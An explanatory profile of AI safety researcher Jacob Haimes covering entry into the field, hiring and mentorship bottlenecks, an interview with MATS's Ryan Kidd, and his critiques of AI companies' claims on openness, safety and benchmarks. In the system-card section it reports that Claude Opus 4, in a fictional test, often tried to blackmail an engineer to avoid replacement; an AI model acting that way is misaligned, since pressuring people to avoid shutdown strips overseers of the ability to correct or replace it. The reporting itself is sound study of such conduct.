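# Jacob Haimes on entering AI safety, judging AI companies and choosing what to work on

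## Why newcomers struggle to enter AI safety, and how Haimes got in

Jacob Haimes is a researcher and podcaster in Colorado who works on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Much of his public work concerns field-building, which means bringing new people into the field and training them through courses, fellowships, hackathons and grants. He came to the field as an outsider in 2023 and wrote down what he found while he was still looking for a way in.

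Haimes studied mechanical engineering at the University of Colorado, Boulder, then took a one-year master's degree there in computational modelling, which led to two robotics papers. From May 2022 to January 2024 he co-led information systems at a healthcare clinic. In October 2023 he founded Kairos.fm, the podcast network that carries his interview show Into AI Safety and muckrAIkers, on which he and Igor Krawczuk examine AI companies' claims. In February 2024 he began managing research projects at Apart Research, a remote-first non-profit that brings people into safety research through hackathons and fellowships. That month he also became an AI safety specialist at the Odyssean Institute, a think tank, and began leading discussion groups for BlueDot Impact, which runs widely taken online courses on AI safety and governance. His undated CV lists all three roles as current, but the BlueDot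 work had ended by September 2025, when he wrote of it in the past tense in the notes to Into AI Safety's *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025). A 2025 funding appeal from Apart Research listed him as a research assistant, so his title there has varied.

### The argument of the 2023 post

In *Documenting Journey Into AI Safety*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Haimes wrote that he at first saw two ways into AI safety. He could upskill, which in this field means learning the necessary skills outside a degree, and apply for jobs, or he could do a PhD with a safety focus and enter afterward.

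He asked around and decided against the PhD for three reasons. Most of the people he consulted thought a doctorate is worthwhile when the student already knows which problem to work on, and he didn't. The field was small and growing, so early work had a better chance of shaping what came later. And AI that could transform society might arrive so soon that the field needed as many people as possible immediately. The last two reasons would count against a PhD for almost anyone, not just Haimes, but they depend on guesses about timing. A reader who expects the decisive years to be far off could use the same reasoning to choose graduate school. It also matters that he already had a master's.

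The same people told him that courses help up to a point, but that they had learned more from contributing to real research or projects. When he asked where to do that, they pointed him to Discord servers, job boards, research groups, grants and a few companies that would look good on a CV without doing much for safety. When he read the vacancies, he found that most employers wanted five or more years of relevant work, or a master's degree, with a PhD preferred. Many of the posts open to beginners required a move to Washington, the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and competition for all the beginner posts was fierce. Haimes concluded that when people in the field say it needs more people, they mean "sufficiently experienced and credentialed people".

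He then asked what a PhD provides and named two things, a fairly stable salary for three to five years and practice at research under someone who knows far more. People can get that practice outside a university, but only if someone is able to supervise them. A field that recruits quickly will always have too few supervisors, because its experts cannot guide every newcomer, continue their own research and still have a life. So the community was discouraging people from entering the one institution that reliably supplies supervision while offering very little in its place. This mentor-bottleneck argument is the best part of the post, but it leaves out the salary. People upskilling on evenings and weekends usually aren't paid to learn, as doctoral students are.

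### What a recording can replace

Haimes could not create more mentors, so he proposed to share the advice he received with the many people who had nobody to ask. He would record his own career change, including his progress through courses, the changes in his views, and his conversations with peers and mentors (with their permission), and publish the useful parts as a podcast. In *Into AI Safety Podcast*, Haimes (2023) called the show an amplifier of the mentorship he received and "a mentorship proxy" for others making the same move. He acknowledged from the start that it would be worse than having a mentor of one's own.

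Recordings can replace some parts of a mentor's job better than others, and they convey practical know-how fairly well. In an early episode, Esben Kran, a co-founder of Apart, went through Haimes's draft application for Open Philanthropy's career-transition funding, covering the proposal, personal statement, budget and CV. First-time applicants rarely get to hear an experienced reader do that. Haimes did not get the funding, but he published the session anyway as a resource for other applicants. In *Applications w/ Alice Rigg*, he and Rigg, an interpretability researcher from Ottawa, compared notes on applying to research and mentorship programmes. Another episode covered the methods and tools he used to keep up with new AI work, and a short one explained how to start a podcast like his.

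Even someone who listens to every episode of Into AI Safety doesn't get comments on their own work or a reference from it. MATS Research, which runs a selective fellowship pairing new researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It found that employers learn most about a candidate from having worked with them directly or from the strong endorsement of a colleague they trust, and less from credentials, interviews and even publications. A more basic problem is that if the field mainly lacks supervisors, better-informed applicants will improve the applicant pool but won't help the field take people on any faster.

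The show has since moved away from the plan. Into AI Safety's *All Episodes* page lists 35 episodes, and 19 of the most recent 20 are conversations with guests. The show's stated aim is now to help anyone, whatever their background, join the discussion about the rules that should govern AI. The change was probably unavoidable, because within months Haimes was no longer a newcomer and had less of a beginner's progress to record.

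Haimes also acknowledged that someone without mentors who offers to broadcast mentors' advice might be trying to get the best mentors for himself. In response, he promised to mentor others once he had the skill, and said nobody should consider the series when deciding whether to mentor him. He has at least partly kept the promise, since his CV mentions more than 45 people he worked with closely as a BlueDot facilitator. But he could not ensure that the series would have no influence, because mentors who know a session will have an audience cannot set that knowledge aside, and a host spends hours with people listeners never meet. Kran's organisation took Haimes on in February 2024, though the podcast may not have been the reason, since he had already won one of its hackathons. Still, making the show very likely did more for his career than listening to it could do for anyone else's.

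### From a course to a job

His own route started with failure. He messaged people and channels on Discord, applied for everything that would have him, and got nowhere.

The route that eventually worked for Haimes began with a BlueDot course on AI governance, which he took with a cohort (a small group that meets regularly to discuss the readings) while working full-time. Through the group he found a researcher willing to collaborate on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal parts. He also followed the forums, where he saw Linda Linsefors's call for research leads at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which leads propose projects and newcomers join their teams. He wasn't sure he qualified, so he wrote to ask, and Linsefors told him he could be a good fit. He then wrote several drafts of his research proposal and said he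 had learned a lot from the drafting alone.

The podcast began in October 2023. In November his team entered a hackathon in Apart's Alignment Jam series. It was on evals, the tests researchers use to find out what a model can do. As he reported in *Hackathon and Staying Up-to-Date in AI*, they took first place with "Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets", and he turned the team's working sessions into podcast episodes. By February he had left the clinic and was managing projects at Apart and leading cohorts at BlueDot, much like the one he had started in. Haimes has since credited Apart with starting his career in the field.

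A reader of the 2023 post, who also had a day job, asked in the comments where to find groups working on particular problems. Haimes replied that he had spent a lot of time looking for opportunities, but that waiting for them had been far less effective than "forging opportunities myself". He suggested applying for a BlueDot cohort, which he thought worthwhile even for people who had already done the readings on their own. He had read the technical safety course alone and taken the governance course in a group, which led to his first collaborator.

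A smaller lesson from the AI Safety Camp episode, and perhaps the easiest to copy, is that Haimes asked before ruling himself out, which took one message.

This is one person's path, and he had advantages. By the time of the post his job was stable and had become part-time, which gave him an income and free hours. He cited it as a reason he was confident he would eventually find mentors. People who try to create their own opportunities and fail seldom write about it. According to Apart Research, by 2025 more than 3,500 people had taken part in its hackathons, 105 researchers had gone through its longer fellowship, and it had counted 26 placements at other organisations. Many of the 3,500 came for a weekend and didn't want to change jobs, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they are a reason to keep expectations modest.

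### Whether the diagnosis still holds

Mostly it does, and for beginners the position has probably become worse.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) is the best check on his complaint about vacancies. It counts every role that eight AI safety organisations had open in their own hiring systems on 17 June 2026, 69 in all. About four of them (6%) were within reach of someone early in a career, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior" or that the employer asked for two years' experience at most. Another 46% had an explicitly senior title. Only 11 listings gave a minimum number of years, and the median was four, close to the five that had put Haimes off. The sample is small, and nearly half of the roles carried neither kind of marker, so a capable beginner might have had a chance at some of them. But organisations also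 fill many posts through their networks without advertising, which may make entry harder than the count suggests. Early-career openings do seem to be scarce, though the exact percentage is less certain.

Competition has grown to match. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the organisations' side. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. The professionals had plenty of credentials and an average of 15 years of experience but were still struggling, so Haimes's 2023 diagnosis that the field wanted experience and credentials needs correcting. One of them went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that in practice tested familiarity with the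 community: which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had joined, and whether they knew the vocabulary. So the experience that counts is experience inside the field, or at least experience that someone inside can vouch for. The sample may lean towards the frustrated, because most of the job-seekers had responded to an earlier article by the same team, and the interviewers did not separate those who had since found work from those still trying.

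MATS Research reached the same conclusion about mentors as Haimes, but from the employers' side. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more, so organisations pick people who need hardly any supervision. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told Haimes in 2026 that mentorship was still the main bottleneck. Some caution is warranted because MATS itself provides mentorship and its report synthesises impressions from interviews. MATS also found exceptions among some large organisations, which had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

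Funding is a bigger part of the problem than Haimes allowed in 2023. In November 2025 Apart Research reported that it could not take on all its qualified applicants without more money. Its programmes rely heavily on research project managers, who keep a team of newcomers on course and help them turn their work into a paper. Haimes had this job himself. If these managers can do part of what a senior mentor does, donors can ease the shortage by funding more managers, which looks like a better answer to his problem than recorded conversations were.

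The 2023 post did not mention the effect of AI coding tools on junior jobs. Hiring managers told MATS Research that senior engineers get much more out of these tools than juniors do, because they notice when the generated code is badly designed, while juniors tend to accept it. Organisations expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Running someone else's experiments used to be a natural first job in research, and there will be less of that work.

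Haimes's remaining advice is to make one's own opportunities. Applying has become an even poorer use of time than it was. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* roughly calculates that if 500 people each spend four hours on an application, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and only four of those hours benefit the person who spent them. A project at least leaves something to show. Five of the 18 job-seekers had turned to building their own initiatives. But one who was told to demonstrate agency by building something couldn't find anyone to explain what sort of project would count, and seven reached a point where they could no longer sustain the effort. Such unpaid work favours people with savings or a partner's income.

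It also favours people who can travel. In 2025 Apart Research called its remote, part-time format essential for people changing careers midway. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey* describes an Apart fellowship for 2026 that is full-time and in person, and lasts six to eight weeks. Haimes had a clinic job in Colorado and would have had trouble accepting a place.

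## Judging training programmes and choosing a role

Like Apart, MATS wants its fellows in one place. One of the largest fellowships, it brings most of its fellows to Berkeley or London for about three months. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. It reports having 631 alumni and says 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

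In February 2026 Haimes interviewed Ryan Kidd, then co-executive director of MATS, for Into AI Safety's *Scaling AI Safety Through Mentorship w/ Dr. Ryan Kidd*. Kidd had trained as a physicist and was one of five participants in the MATS pilot before he took over running the programme. The conversation was friendly, but Haimes pressed him on several things a newcomer should know before committing three months to a programme.

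Neither man is neutral. Haimes works on the curriculum of Apart's fellowship, so he was questioning the head of a larger rival. He has also worked for BlueDot. Kidd advises several of the programmes he recommended, including SPAR, Pivotal and Catalyze Impact.

### Who chooses the mentors

Kidd attributed the survival of MATS partly to how it dealt with Coefficient Giving, a large funder that had rejected an application from Haimes when it was called Open Philanthropy. Kidd had tried to work out how the funder made decisions, then copied its method by filling a mentor selection committee with the experts it would have consulted. Haimes said this sounded like a red flag, or at least an orange one, because MATS seemed to be choosing mentors based on what would bring in money.

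"Not at all," said Kidd. Grant managers did discuss which research they wanted to support in the early days, but MATS had chosen its mentors without consulting Coefficient Giving for at least two and a half years. He thought other funders had been pickier. He said 275 people applied to be mentors for the summer 2026 programme, and 30 advisors reviewed them. MATS accepted the top 10% outright and rejected the bottom 40%. In the middle group, staff judged returning mentors by their past ratings and picked new ones partly to cover a range of research agendas, including some long shots. MATS turned away about 80% of applicants overall, which leaves roughly 55 mentors. About half of them came from the middle group, where the judgement of MATS's own staff counts most.

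The mentors then choose the fellows. MATS calls this a "chain of trust" and published a description of it so that funders and collaborators could have confidence in the results.

Kidd's reply deals with interference in particular decisions, but a funder doesn't need to interfere if the committee is made up of people whose advice it already takes. MATS keeps the advisors' names internal so that they will rate prospective mentors honestly, as anonymous peer reviewers do. That is a decent reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't check how much the committee overlaps with the funder's own advisors and have to take its independence on trust.

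Kidd also said that other funders find it very hard to discover anything worth funding that Coefficient Giving has missed. This is hard to reconcile with his claim, a little later, that many things that deserve money don't get it. He said this happens because founders of new projects often can't find a way into the network of advisors, which is close to Haimes's original worry. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in the field, and adds that constraints on its positioning rule out whole groups of projects.

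MATS still covers a range of topics, and its mentors have included people working on digital sentience and on totalitarian uses of AI. But its selection probably reflects what established people in the field consider good research, so an applicant with unusual interests would benefit from reading the list of mentors before writing an application.

### Moving to the Bay Area

Haimes, who works remotely from Colorado, granted that being in Berkeley has value, though he doesn't personally like it. Kidd went much further, saying that for someone in the US who wants a job in technical safety, moving to the Bay Area is "just a no-brainer", much as actors go to Los Angeles and financiers to New York. Much of what people in the field know never gets written down, he said, sometimes because it would look bad in public, and those who work in the shared offices hear it in conversation. He admitted that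 many people can't afford the move. He also recalled that in the summer of 2022 everyone came to the Bay and very few got jobs.

For people who can't or won't move, Kidd suggested going for three months through MATS, Astra or one of the London programmes (Pivotal and LASR Labs), then taking the contacts home and perhaps starting a local group. For those who need to stay where they are, he suggested BlueDot's courses and SPAR, a mentorship programme with remote places. (Kairos, which runs SPAR, is unrelated to Haimes's Kairos.fm.) He acknowledged that remote programmes are worse. Even if he met all 300 participants at a SPAR careers fair, that would create far fewer connections than if the 300 came to the Bay and each met a thousand people.

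The arithmetic is right, but a beginner doesn't need a thousand connections. Haimes got started with one collaborator from an online course and one message to Linda Linsefors.

The three-month stay is also a limited alternative, because the programmes that offer it are very hard to get into. Zurek reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. People with small children, or jobs that won't be held for them, may also be unable to leave even for three months. Kidd said that MATS had always allowed remote participants and would pay for their flights even if they could come for only a week. But its notice for the January 2027 cohort offers remote places only to "exceptional candidates on a case-by-case basis".

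Haimes had also begun to ask how the concentration of people in one region affects the field, but Kidd answered mostly with the advantages for the person who moves there. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a disadvantage for the field: young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving "the field's ideological island". When people share knowledge only in private offices, nobody outside can correct it.

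Kidd is probably right about technical jobs in the US. His memory of 2022 is still a good argument for getting an offer or a fellowship before moving.

### The people who don't get in

Field-builders often recruit as widely as they can and then support the strongest. Haimes objected that this hurts everyone else, and gave himself as an example. He had come to believe he should work on AI safety, but because he wasn't going to move to the Bay Area, he couldn't get the support to contribute as he felt he should.

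Kidd replied that MATS picks the people who can most quickly become research leads and field-builders, rather than the people it could help most, because leads and field-builders increase the number of people the field can absorb. Many alumni have mentored at AI Safety Camp or SPAR. MATS also has more good mentors than it can use, at least a hundred by his estimate, and he passes their names to other programmes. He added that technical work requires some minimum level of ability, probably a high one, but that there are other jobs for good communicators and operators.

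This makes sense as a strategy for the field, but Haimes was asking about the individual, who benefits only if alumni create places faster than recruiters attract applicants. Kidd gave no figures for that. In 2023 MATS Research had acknowledged the concern that programmes were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, but its response was about its own alumni, who had already got into a programme.

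Kidd's answer also affects how to interpret the 75% of alumni who work in safety, because a programme that selects people who are nearly ready will have a good placement record whatever it teaches them. However, MATS published a report in 2024 that, according to Zurek, found that the programme itself had a significant effect. Someone comparing fellowships should ask for this kind of evidence and pay less attention to the placement rate.

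*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026, a rate of 5–6%. It also found that in three earlier cohorts, the information in the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave successful applicants. Scores on CodeSignal, a coding test that some mentors use, predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings.

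Some of that weakness is to be expected, because only people who passed the filters received ratings, and small differences in score among people who all did well on a test predict little. But the lack of ratings for rejected applicants is also a problem for Kidd's belief that MATS seldom rejects people who are really good, because nobody knows how those applicants would have performed. A rejection from MATS is therefore weak evidence about a person's ability, and it makes sense for anyone who receives one to apply elsewhere.

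Zurek makes some suggestions that are easy to carry out and would help Haimes's unplaced recruits sooner than a larger ecosystem would. Programmes could list similar openings in their rejection emails, tell applicants when they met the standard but there was no room, and let those who narrowly missed out go straight to an interview at another programme. Kidd already does something like this for mentors.

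### Research skill and the case for a PhD

*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 MATS survey based on 31 interviews, divides the people that safety organisations want into three types. Connectors open new research directions, iterators advance existing ones, and amplifiers manage and support other people's research. Large AI companies and very small safety organisations mostly wanted experienced iterators, while safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff gave priority to both iterators and amplifiers.

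Haimes worried about the number of iterators. A friend had told him that the field was training "paralegals, not lawyers", meaning people who help existing researchers work faster but don't start research of their own. In a field this young, he said, somebody has to explore what nobody has explored yet.

Kidd thought the comparison misdescribed iterators. An iterator, as he uses the term, has good research judgement and forms original hypotheses, but works within an established approach, as he did during his doctorate in quantum physics. The people who run labs tell him they already have more ideas than they can carry out. He asked those who think all the current ideas are bad and want radically new ones how they would recognise a good one.

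Haimes said his doubt came from meeting one or two MATS alumni who had very good technical skills but were weaker than he wanted at the research process: framing a hypothesis rigorously, testing it and analysing the results. One or two people out of several hundred are very little evidence. Haimes also has reason to notice this weakness in particular, because Apart's fellowship strongly emphasises participants' own research ideas, while MATS fellows join a mentor's stream.

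But employers interviewed by MATS Research in late 2025 gave the worry some support. They wanted iterators then, as Kidd said, but a majority of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more day-to-day experimental work. MATS named research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Some employers found that three-month projects were often too short to tell independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. Forecasts of hiring needs can easily be wrong, but a newcomer who plans to build a career on running other people's experiments should take this one seriously.

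Kidd did not claim to have solved the problem. Halfway through, fellows write a research plan explaining what risk their work addresses and how it would help. Whether they may stay on for an extension depends largely on this plan. There are also workshops, but mentors vary a lot in how much they teach about forming hypotheses, and in his view selection matters more than training. He had read widely on how to develop research taste but had not found a solid way to teach it. The main thing, he said, is to keep having ideas and testing whether they work.

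Haimes agreed and said this was why the PhD exists, since it lets a student make many attempts while a supervisor gives pointers and catches bad habits before they become ingrained.

In 2023 he had decided against a doctorate, partly because transformative AI might arrive too soon. Kidd's closing advice in 2026 conflicts with that reason. Kidd told listeners to stop fixing on 2027 and to plan for later dates if they were not ready to contribute now, since the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2033 and "you could do a PhD in that time". When Kidd said that artificial general intelligence arrives after 2033 in half of all futures, Haimes corrected him, saying that the figure referred to half of all Metaculus predictors.

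Haimes may still have chosen well, because his master's work had already taken him through the research process more than once. The case for a PhD is stronger for someone coming straight from a bachelor's degree or from software engineering, who has more to gain from the apprenticeship. MATS has also moved towards longer training. Its fellows can apply for extensions of 6 to 12 months, and in 2026 it launched a Residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months. However, the Residency is for people pursuing an ambitious research agenda, which most beginners don't have yet.

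### Operations work and the amplifier

Kidd described amplifiers as plural, because they do many kinds of work; liminal, because they stand between research and operations; and relational, because they succeed through what other people achieve. Haimes said he would count himself as one. He suggested that technically trained people avoid operations jobs because of a stigma, since such a job feels like a step down after years spent on technical skills. He and Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot had compared notes on how people's faces fall at events when someone says they work in operations.

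Kidd wasn't sure that the stigma reduced applications. MATS had plenty of applicants for its operations roles and had recently hired only 2 to 3% of them. He also distinguished amplifiers from operations staff, whom Haimes had grouped together. The closest equivalent to an amplifier in the technology industry is a technical program manager, who may not write much code but has to understand the engineers who do. Most of MATS's research managers have backgrounds in academia, data science or similar work, while its operations staff have mostly done operations at well-run companies. Kidd said effective altruists had for years made the mistake of calling everything except research "operations".

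The distinction is useful, but the hiring rate doesn't address Haimes's point, which was about who applies. A vacancy can attract many applicants even if few of them have technical knowledge. Kairos and Constellation reported in April 2026 that non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements. They distinguish "hard" operations, such as finance and law, where an experienced professional from outside the field can usually do the job, from "soft" operations, such as running programmes, which require knowledge of the field.

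That supports Haimes on the shortage but is less clear about the cause. By the same count, research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 and programmes for other roles about 300, so most newcomers never see a route into this work. Kairos and Constellation had an interest in describing the gap as large, because they were announcing a programme to fill it. Technical jobs also tend to pay better. Status probably matters too, and Kidd eventually agreed that it did. His staff had told him about the falling faces, and he complained of an "elitist academic culture". MATS tries to counter this by having operations staff give talks and comment on strategy, though it still follows the market on salaries.

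Training for amplifiers has improved a little since the interview. Kidd said in February that no good training process existed for them. In the autumn MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders, and Kairos and Constellation planned to take 15 to 30 people over the summer for their three-month Generator Residency.

Research management looks like the best opening mentioned in the interview for someone with a technical background who prefers working with people to running experiments. Kidd also usefully advises learning technical skills first, because they are harder to acquire on the job than operations skills, which people can pick up by joining a well-run organisation.

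### Expertise from other fields

Haimes asked Kidd what applicants most often get wrong. Kidd said they think they have to fit a particular mould, and mentioned colleagues who had come to AI safety in their late fifties or early sixties after long careers elsewhere. Haimes added that people shouldn't discount their existing expertise, because it is often unusual and valuable for safety in some way.

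Some evidence supports his view of the value. In *AI safety is maturing*, several participants suggested that a competent senior professional can learn enough about the field in weeks for most generalist roles, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. Zurek is more doubtful about field-building jobs, which she thinks require a feel for the organisations and their priorities that people don't get from a reading group.

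In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, thirteen experienced professionals said that entering the field was the most complicated career change they had ever made. Experienced applicants will often have to explain to employers how their old work is relevant to the new job, because recruiters may not work it out on their own.

Haimes had already discussed exclusion in the field in his September 2025 episode of Into AI Safety with Ang, BlueDot's first hire and its product manager. They talked about elitism, echo chambers and gatekeeping, and how BlueDot tries to reduce the harm these cause. Haimes had ties to both Ang, whom he introduced as a good friend, and BlueDot, where he had worked. In the episode notes, he encouraged listeners to apply for jobs at BlueDot and to say that the podcast had sent them.

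BlueDot Impact can fairly claim to be open at the first step, because its courses are free and online. It says more than 10,000 people have taken them. But it now also runs in-person programmes to give people "the context and connections needed to get started", and most of its staff are in San Francisco and London. Someone who can't travel can learn the material online but will still have trouble meeting the people who hire.

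## Reading AI companies' claims about openness, safety and capability

Many of the jobs these programmes lead to are at AI companies or depend on their models, so a newcomer also has to judge what the companies say about themselves. Haimes has tested their claims in an essay and a research paper, and he and Krawczuk do so regularly on muckrAIkers. In the notes to *Understanding AI World Models w/ Chris Canal*, he wrote that one of the show's aims is to help listeners understand the motives behind such claims. He usually starts out suspicious of the companies, which has worked better for some kinds of claim than for others.

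### Open source

Since 1998, software developers have agreed that a program is "open source" if its source code is available to read and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Haimes (2024) argued in *"Open Source AI" is a lie, but it doesn't have to be* that most AI models released as "open source" don't deserve the name.

Source code can't fully describe a model, he wrote, because a model has three components. The architecture is the structure of the neural network, and code can describe that. The training process includes the methods, the data and the checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model saved along the way. The weights are the numbers the model ends up with. Haimes compared them to an executable file, which a computer can run but a person can't usefully read. (The comparison undersells weights a little, since developers can adapt a model by training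 it further, which is much harder to do with an executable.)

A company that publishes only its model's weights gets the goodwill that comes with the term "open source" while keeping the part its rivals want most. Haimes's example was the French company Mistral, whose founder had repeatedly said that its competitive advantage was its training data and how it filtered and generated that data. Haimes said Mistral and Meta had both lobbied for lighter regulation of "open source" models, and he cited recital 104 of the EU's AI Act as a sign that the lobbying was working. The recital relaxes some duties, but developers must still publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy, so the gain is smaller than he implied.

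He also overstated the restrictions on Meta's Llama 3, writing that the licence shut out Meta's competitors and anyone who might make a lot of money from the model. The licence actually required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate one. That restriction still means Llama 3 isn't open source, because an open source licence can't discriminate between users. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a commenter on the essay, pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had testified under oath in 2023 that Llama was not open source, but was calling it open source on social media a few months later.

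Haimes proposed four terms. Open source models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI, which was still a draft at the time. Shared weights models have weights that people can easily obtain, but don't meet the rest of the definition. "Open release" covers both and is useful in discussions of security, where it matters that anyone can run the model. Closed source models can be run only by their owner, and everyone else sends them queries.

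Another commenter, Anish Tondwalkar, objected that Mistral seemed to fit neither term. It had released its weights under Apache 2.0, an open source licence, and the draft definition didn't require anyone to publish training data. Haimes replied that the draft did require documentation of the data, which Mistral hadn't provided. The final definition, which the Open Source Initiative published as version 1.0 in October 2024, supports him. It requires the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

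But developers still don't have to release the data itself. A third commenter, Remmelt, had complained that without the data nobody can retrain the model, and outsiders end up adjusting a black box. Haimes's scheme adopts the official definition, so a model could get his top label even if it can't be reproduced exactly.

Haimes conceded too much to the companies when he wrote that it "simply isn't possible" to store the training data for every model separately. He put the largest text dataset used so far at about 45 terabytes. That is roughly right, because nine trillion words at six bytes each come to 54 terabytes, but three 20-terabyte hard drives would hold it. A non-profit runs Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that he put at ten times the size in a footnote. Storing checkpoints is manageable too. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per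 parameter, so a hundred checkpoints would need 14 terabytes. The makers of Amber and OLMo, two of the models he listed as open source, publish their training data. Copyright, privacy and competition explain the companies' secrecy better than disk space does, which strengthens his case against them.

The scheme also works for later models, such as Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot made public in July 2025. Kimi K2 is an open release, and it is a shared weights model because Moonshot published neither the training data nor the complete training code. People with the weights can test what the model does but can't check what it learned from.

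### Safety

In August 2025 the two hosts argued in muckrAIkers' *The Co-opting of Safety* that technology companies had taken over the word "safety" and turned it into a weapon. They began with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that had recently called itself "MechaHitler". They contrasted safety engineering with what AI companies call alignment. A safety engineer works out how a particular system could hurt people in a particular use, and has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable. Alignment usually means getting a model to behave as its developer intends, which doesn't establish that a hospital or a bank can safely rely on it. The hosts also called it a myth that making a model safer must make it less capable, an idea known as the "alignment tax".

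*Safetywashing*, a paper on the episode's reading list, gives the argument some quantitative support. It found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a company can report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model. The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* makes a similar case about the military, arguing that industry-led safety efforts are weakening long-established protocols. Neither source shows that companies blur the meaning of "safety" on purpose, and many researchers outside the companies use the word just as loosely.

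In December 2024, Haimes and Krawczuk, the hosts of *muckrAIkers*, called the system card for OpenAI's o1 a marketing gimmick that perverted an idea meant to increase transparency. Companies publish system cards with new models to describe the models' abilities and risks and how they were tested.

The o1 system card contains some things that an advertisement normally wouldn't. OpenAI (2024) wrote in its introduction that training models to reason step by step could bring substantial benefits but also increase the risks that come with greater intelligence. OpenAI also rated o1's risk on a scale of low, medium, high and critical, and said it could deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place.

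A rule like that is only as good as the test behind it. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a defender of the release who said that the risk evaluations had used an earlier version of the model, which followed instructions less well, and that they were meant to certify that models aren't dangerous more than to show off their abilities. That purpose makes the problem worse, because testing a weaker version can miss a danger in the one people get. This criticism is more useful than "marketing" because OpenAI could fix the problem by testing the final model.

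Company reports have also become more candid in places. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The test was set at a fictional company and designed to leave the model few other options. Anthropic also reported little evidence of systematic deception or hidden goals. That reassuring finding deserves less trust than the embarrassing one because Anthropic was investigating itself.

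### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Haimes suggested a way to weigh such statements in muckrAIkers' *The Enemy of My Enemy is Still a Corporation* (2026), recorded in March. The episode was about Anthropic's refusal to let the US Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week of 24 February to allow unrestricted use. Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, and OpenAI soon signed its own contract. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

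Haimes had expected Anthropic to give in and was surprised when it didn't. Krawczuk sorted the possible motives into three groups. The first is intrinsic motivation, where people at the company believe what they say. The second is rational self-interest, since Anthropic recruits people by presenting itself as the responsible company and could lose them if it publicly abandoned its principles. The third is realpolitik, which is about power. Haimes's version was that a company dealing with Donald Trump has to show there is a line it won't cross, or he will keep asking for more.

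Haimes didn't think the refusal made Anthropic admirable. It came after the company had let Palantir, a defence contractor, build Claude into its products, and at about the time Anthropic dropped a commitment to have certain safeguards in place before training a model. He also said it was highly likely that Palantir's targeting system had helped select an Iranian girls' school that was bombed, but he didn't give evidence for this.

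The three motives can explain almost anything a company does. If Anthropic had given in, self-interest and realpolitik would have explained that just as well. So the motives are useful for thinking about a company, but they are a poor way to predict what it will do.

The advice about evidence is better. Haimes told listeners to look first at binding documents, such as court filings, financial disclosures and use agreements, then to follow the money. A company risks more by lying in court, where it can lose its case, than by publishing a misleading post. LeCun's two accounts of Llama are a good example. Haimes's own example was Anthropic's statement in its lawsuit that it had lost, as he recalled, $10 billion in deals. That was a poor choice, because a company seeking relief from a court has a strong incentive to make its losses look large, and an estimate of lost business is hard to disprove.

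Haimes also applied the idea to himself, saying his opinions make him harder to employ in the field. Krawczuk replied that this shows only that Haimes believes what he says, not that he is right.

Haimes believed the government was using the designation as a punishment. Hegseth had threatened either to expel Anthropic as a danger or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act because its technology was so important, and Haimes thought the two threats made no sense together. When he called the second one nationalisation, Krawczuk corrected him, saying that the act lets the government tell a company what to produce but leaves the same people in charge. Krawczuk noted that this makes the contradiction worse, since those people were supposedly the risk.

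Haimes also cited the timetable, which gave the armed forces six months to remove Claude. They could also apply for exemptions. WBUR (2026) reported that the military had used Anthropic's tools in its attack on Iran one day after the designation. The timetable and the continued use are weak evidence, because an army that depends on a product can't drop it overnight even if the worry is sincere. Haimes wondered whether officials had had less time to remove TikTok from government phones. They had 30 days, but as he said, an app is easier to remove. The contradictory threats are better evidence, and they make his reading the more likely one.

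### Benchmark scores

Companies also advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks are public, so a model may have been trained on the questions. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure how much this raises scores.

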